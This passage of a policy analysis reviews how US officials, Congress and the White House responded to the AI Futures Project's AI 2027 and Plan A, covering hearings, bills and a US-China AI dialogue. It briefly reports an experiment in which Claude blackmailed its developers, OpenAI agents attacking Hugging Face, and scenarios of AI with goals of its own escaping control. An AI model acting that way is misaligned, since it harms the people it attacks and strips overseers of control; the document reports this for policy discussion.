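No one knows how long it would take to reach such a standard, or whether 19 out of 20 would be good enough when the one failure could be an AI capable of taking over. If Lifland is right that alignment will take many years, companies would fail honest audits for most of that time.

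## How have policymakers responded?

Vice President JD Vance says he read Kokotajlo's paper, and Kokotajlo testified before a Senate subcommittee in September 2026. There is good evidence that some people in power know the AI Futures Project's work, but very little that they have adopted a policy because of it. Other officials may have read the work without citing it.

### What Vance said about a pause

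In February 2025, two months before *AI 2027* came out, Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, as Adamson and Madhani (2025) reported in *JD Vance says AI is ‘on par with the invention of the steam engine’*. That May he gave an interview in Rome to the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat, who had just published a conversation with Kokotajlo, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025).

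Vance hadn't listened to that episode, but he told Douthat in *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump’s Most Controversial Policies* (2025), "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on." He didn't name the paper. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* later reported that it was *AI 2027*.

Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know. He feared that if the United States paused and China didn't, Americans would end up "enslaved to PRC-mediated AI", meaning AI run by the People's Republic of China.

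Vice President Vance treated a pause as a serious question, but his response to *AI 2027* gives somewhat more reason for pessimism than optimism. He took from the scenario the need to keep up with China, which is also why OpenBrain's committee votes to carry on in the race ending. When Douthat asked about the dangers of AI, Vance talked about teenagers who come to prefer chatbots to people, and about hackers who could make bank accounts unsafe. He didn't mention an AI with goals of its own. He was optimistic about jobs because cash machines hadn't put bank tellers out of work. His fear of Chinese AI also assumes that China would control what it built, but China loses control of its AI in both endings of *AI 2027*.

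Still, Vance was objecting to a pause by one country alone. *AI 2040: Plan A*, published 14 months later, is largely an attempt to answer that objection.

Vance also said that the American government wasn't equipped to give full moral leadership on AI and that he hoped the Pope would. When Leo XIV issued an encyclical on AI, Vance said the administration had found "the right balance" between safety and innovation but would have to keep working on it, according to The Dialog. By September 2026 he sounded warier. Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026) reported that he was uneasy about some uses of AI and about people treating it as a person, which were much the same worries he had in Rome.

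### What Congress has heard

Lawmakers were discussing the themes of *AI 2027* within three months of its publication. At a House hearing on China in June 2025, Nathaniel Moran asked about the risks of automated AI research, and Jill Tokuda asked what would happen if China or Russia lost control of an advanced system. Seth Moulton proposed an agreement with rivals along the lines of the Geneva Conventions. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* covered remarks by seven members, but none of those it quoted named *AI 2027*, and they had other sources. Tokuda was responding to a witness who had just warned the committee about superintelligence, and Neal Dunn brought up an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude blackmailed its developers.

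Congress became much more alarmed in September 2026. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) linked the alarm to warnings from Anthropic insiders that AI could end humanity. Sam Silverman, a policy adviser, said in Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* that most politicians were hearing from an AI researcher for the first time. If he is right, *AI 2027* had not reached most of them in the 17 months since its publication.

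When Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an investigation of OpenAI, he mentioned the Anthropic researchers who had spoken out that week in his letter to Altman, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). Maria Cantwell cited the Hugging Face attack at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing to argue for federal testing. Casar, Ramirez and colleagues asked the House speaker for hearings because of a recent incident and the threat of mass unemployment. Representative Dave Min, a California Democrat, feared "a revolution" if lawmakers didn't start thinking ahead about the challenges of AI, according to an article posted by his office.

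Hawley's subcommittee gave the authors their most direct hearing. On September 30, Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, told it that there was about a 50% chance of companies automating AI research by the end of 2028. He made two recommendations:

- The industry should become much more transparent. METR had been allowed to investigate only one of several incidents at OpenAI, and had six days on the premises.
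- AI companies should use less of their computing power to improve AI. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic spend about half of it on AI research, and suggested cutting this to something like 10%.

The suggested cut is large, though 10% is twice what companies would have left for their own research in the AI Futures Project's August example. Kokotajlo also told the senators they could tell whether companies were really slowing down by checking whether progress toward automated research had visibly slowed. He mentioned neither *AI 2027* nor an agreement with China in his five-minute talk. Leaving out the agreement fits the project's newer view that domestic rules may have to come first, and a Senate subcommittee can also do something about domestic rules.

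According to a viewer's comment on the testimony, Senator Hawley wanted clear liability for companies whose AI causes harm, and Kokotajlo called this necessary but insufficient. The project had already made the same argument in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*.

### The White House

President Trump's policy has been to win the AI race. In July 2025 the White House published *Winning the AI Race: America's AI Action Plan*, whose three pillars were innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security, according to a statement by Obernolte, a Republican congressman. Dean Ball, who wrote the 2024 op-ed with Kokotajlo, worked on the plan as a White House adviser. He knew the case for transparency well, but had disagreed with Kokotajlo about SB 1047.

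Trump rejected the alarm over AI in Congress when it peaked. On September 14, 2026, he posted that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that emergency regulation would make the US lose the race to China, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. CBS News and the Associated Press reported that Trump said on September 26 that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" and vowed three days later never to "stifle" AI.

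He has been more open to safety checks than these remarks suggest, as long as they are voluntary. He signed the order creating federal reviews of new models and later signed the accord with six AI companies. Hindustan Times reported that he has spoken in favor of kill switches, which would let a developer or the government shut down a dangerous system. Five Democratic senators complained in August that the reviews were unpredictable and their standards opaque, according to *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office.

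None of this would force a company to slow down. Trump accepts that someone should examine the models, but he rejects the idea that development is too fast, and most of the authors' larger proposals depend on that idea.

### The dialogue with China

On September 25, 2026, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios. The Express Tribune reported that the Chinese statement a day later called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November.

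If an American model broke into Chinese systems, Washington could use an incident channel to explain that nobody had ordered an attack, and Beijing might believe it. But Washington can only report incidents it knows about, and it learns about most of them from the companies. Neither California's nor New York's law would have required OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face attack. The channel would therefore work better if Congress also required companies to report incidents to the US government.

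Plan A's verified slowdown depends on agreed limits and inspections of data centers, but in September the two governments announced only that they would talk and share warnings. Trump made his remark about brakes the day after the announcement, so he evidently didn't see the dialogue as a step toward slowing down.

It could still help prepare for verification, which needs engineers from both countries to agree on equipment and test it. That work takes years, and the engineers could start while their governments are still arguing about whether to use the equipment. Before the summit, Senator Chris Van Hollen had asked for something similar, with talks on guardrails and systems for testing models. A technical working group on monitoring chips would be a useful sign of progress, because neither country would need one just to exchange warnings.

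### Plan A's reception

Kokotajlo told Axios that Washington probably wouldn't embrace Plan A, but said, "We think it's still good to recommend what would actually be good." Axios described a gridlocked Congress and an administration that had only just come around to AI safety. Semafor reported early criticism from accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible and reject the idea that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity.

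The plan came out on July 9, 2026, and OpenAI dates its agents' attack on Hugging Face to July 11–13. The attack gave lawmakers a real incident to discuss, which made them more receptive to the general worry but also drew attention away from a long scenario about the 2030s.

The most prominent bill with international provisions is more drastic than Plan A. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence permanently, pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator has set safety rules, and have the United States seek agreements to prevent superintelligence anywhere. The bill, which Sanders's office announced in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, is closer to Plan S, the shutdown that the authors also take seriously, than to a plan for building superintelligence in 2040.

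Sanders had been working toward this before Plan A appeared. In April he held a discussion that included Chinese scientists and dismissed criticism from the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, for inviting them, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026). Less than two weeks later, Trump and Xi were preparing to discuss AI's risks. In *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*, his office said he wanted the two countries' scientists to share technical information and agree on "redlines" for dangerous behavior.

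A simple ban may also be easier to win support for than a staged slowdown. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and favors slowing AI, expects "ban superintelligence" to become the slogan after the next serious incident because voters can understand it immediately. Few candidates will want to explain Plan A to voters, since it has several stages, a ceiling on AI capabilities that rises over time, and data centers built where a rival can bomb them.

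### What the new Congress could pass

By Wiblin's count, Democrats won at least 250 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats in November 2026. If they all voted together, they would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes required to end a filibuster, a delaying tactic that can block most Senate bills. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so they would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 40 in the House.

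Both parties are divided. The Straits Times reported that while Sanders wants a ban, some Democrats prefer tougher safety reviews or mandatory reporting. Among Republicans, Johnson opposed emergency action, but Anna Paulina Luna of Florida asked for a special session on AI. The public is less divided. Wiblin cites polls in which four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want to keep safety rules even if they slow development.

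The table covers measures that lawmakers or advocates have discussed, with the authors' two main proposals at the end.

| Measure | Prospects with both parties | Could Trump block it? |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower protection | Good; Grassley's bill has sponsors from both | Yes, by veto |
| Mandatory incident reports | Fairly good, in Wiblin's view | Yes, by veto |
| Kill switches | Good; there is a bipartisan House bill | Yes, but he has spoken in favor |
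| Better protection of model weights | Good, in Wiblin's view | Yes, by veto |
| Federal tests for nuclear and biological risks | Fairly good; Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar have hopes for a bill | Yes, by veto |
| A joint select committee on AI | Unclear | No |
| Hearings and subpoenas | Good; Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal both wrote to OpenAI | No, though he could withhold federal records |
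| Limits on computing power for AI research | Poor at present | Yes, by veto |
| A verified slowdown with China | Poor at present | Yes; only a president can negotiate it |

The popular measures would do little about the authors' central worry, an AI with its own goals. Cruz and Klobuchar are concerned about people using AI to make weapons. In AI 2027, a kill switch wouldn't have settled the argument at OpenBrain, because the company could already shut down Agent-4 and was deciding whether to do it. Whistleblower protection and incident reports are more useful because they get evidence to people outside the company.

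Wiblin suggests that Congress could bar companies from training more powerful models until they can stop the Chinese government from stealing their model weights. Republicans who would never vote for a pause might vote for that. But American companies can't yet keep out a determined state, so a strict version would halt frontier training until the security work was done. Trump might veto it for that reason, and Congress would probably have to weaken it to get his signature.

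Democrats could get around a veto threat by adding measures to bills the government needs, such as the annual defense bill. Trump could still veto such a bill, as he did in December 2020, though Congress overrode him within ten days. This approach works best for modest provisions, such as funding for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Research on verifying an agreement with China would also fit in a defense bill, and a future president could use the results whatever Trump thinks of them.

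The most detailed existing bill is the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft by Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. It would give the center $100 million a year, adopt transparency rules like those of California and New York, and make frontier developers hire licensed auditors. An aide to Trahan said the version they introduce would also force companies to do what the auditors consider necessary to reduce catastrophic risks, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. That would be much stronger than anything in current US law. In exchange, states couldn't regulate the development of AI models for three years. House Democrats were unwilling to give Republicans a success before the election. Now that the Democrats have won, they can demand a narrower restriction on the states, but the bill would still need Trump's signature.

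Congress can investigate without the president's approval. The House could set up a select committee by majority vote, as Democrats were considering in September. A joint committee would also need the Senate, and so probably some Republican votes, but the two chambers can create one by a resolution that doesn't go to the president. Hawley's subcommittee will have a Democratic chair from January, so the new majority will have to decide whether to continue his investigation. Wiblin wants the majority to ask companies what models they are training, how much computing power they use, and whether they have withheld embarrassing safety results. Even without a new law, the answers would provide some of the disclosure Kokotajlo wants.

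Wiblin thinks it would take another shock at least as great as the Hugging Face attack and Jacob Coxon's resignation to overcome a veto of stronger rules. He advises people to draft good legislation now, since Congress might act within weeks of such an event and most members would know little about the subject. The AI Futures Project's August post already has much of what a drafter would need, including example percentages and ways to check them. It is weakest on legal authority, which Congress could supply.

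### How much the authors have influenced

Most of the measures that governments have adopted originated elsewhere. California's transparency law grew out of SB 1047, which legislators wrote before the op-ed appeared. Ball and Kokotajlo took that bill's whistleblower rules as their starting point. The EU adopted its whistleblower directive in 2019, and its Code of Practice implements the AI Act, which it adopted in 2024. The dialogue with China followed talks that were already under way in May 2026, two months before Plan A.

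The federal whistleblower bill is a more likely case of influence. It would protect employees against threats like the one OpenAI made to Kokotajlo, which became public partly because he refused to sign. The episode plausibly helped the bill, but that influence would have come from his actions in 2024, not from *AI 2027*, which appeared only a month before Grassley introduced the bill.

In November 2026 the Center for American Progress, a large think tank close to the Democrats, published *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, which concerns the threat from automated AI research, the central danger in *AI 2027*. Marsh had proposed such a committee eleven months earlier. This is the most suggestive resemblance, but select committees are a standard way to handle subjects that cross many jurisdictions, and by November Anthropic, METR and more than 1,300 AI company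 employees had all drawn attention to automated research.

Senators have also learned about AI from many other people. Sanders arranged for the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra to brief them privately on September 16, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. Crediting the AI Futures Project with the change in Congress would require explaining why its work mattered more than theirs.

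*AI 2027* may have affected policymakers indirectly. Axios wrote that the scenario created waves among AI researchers, and it was researchers' warnings that alarmed Congress. The scenario may have shaped how some of those researchers thought about the danger, or they may have reached the same view from what they saw at work.

The AI Futures Project's future influence should be easier to detect, because some of its newer proposals are unusual. Many people want transparency or a slower pace, but few would independently propose that companies do AI research only with models at least nine months old, or reserve a quarter of their computing power for published safety work. If a bill in the next Congress contains either rule, its drafters probably read the project's work.
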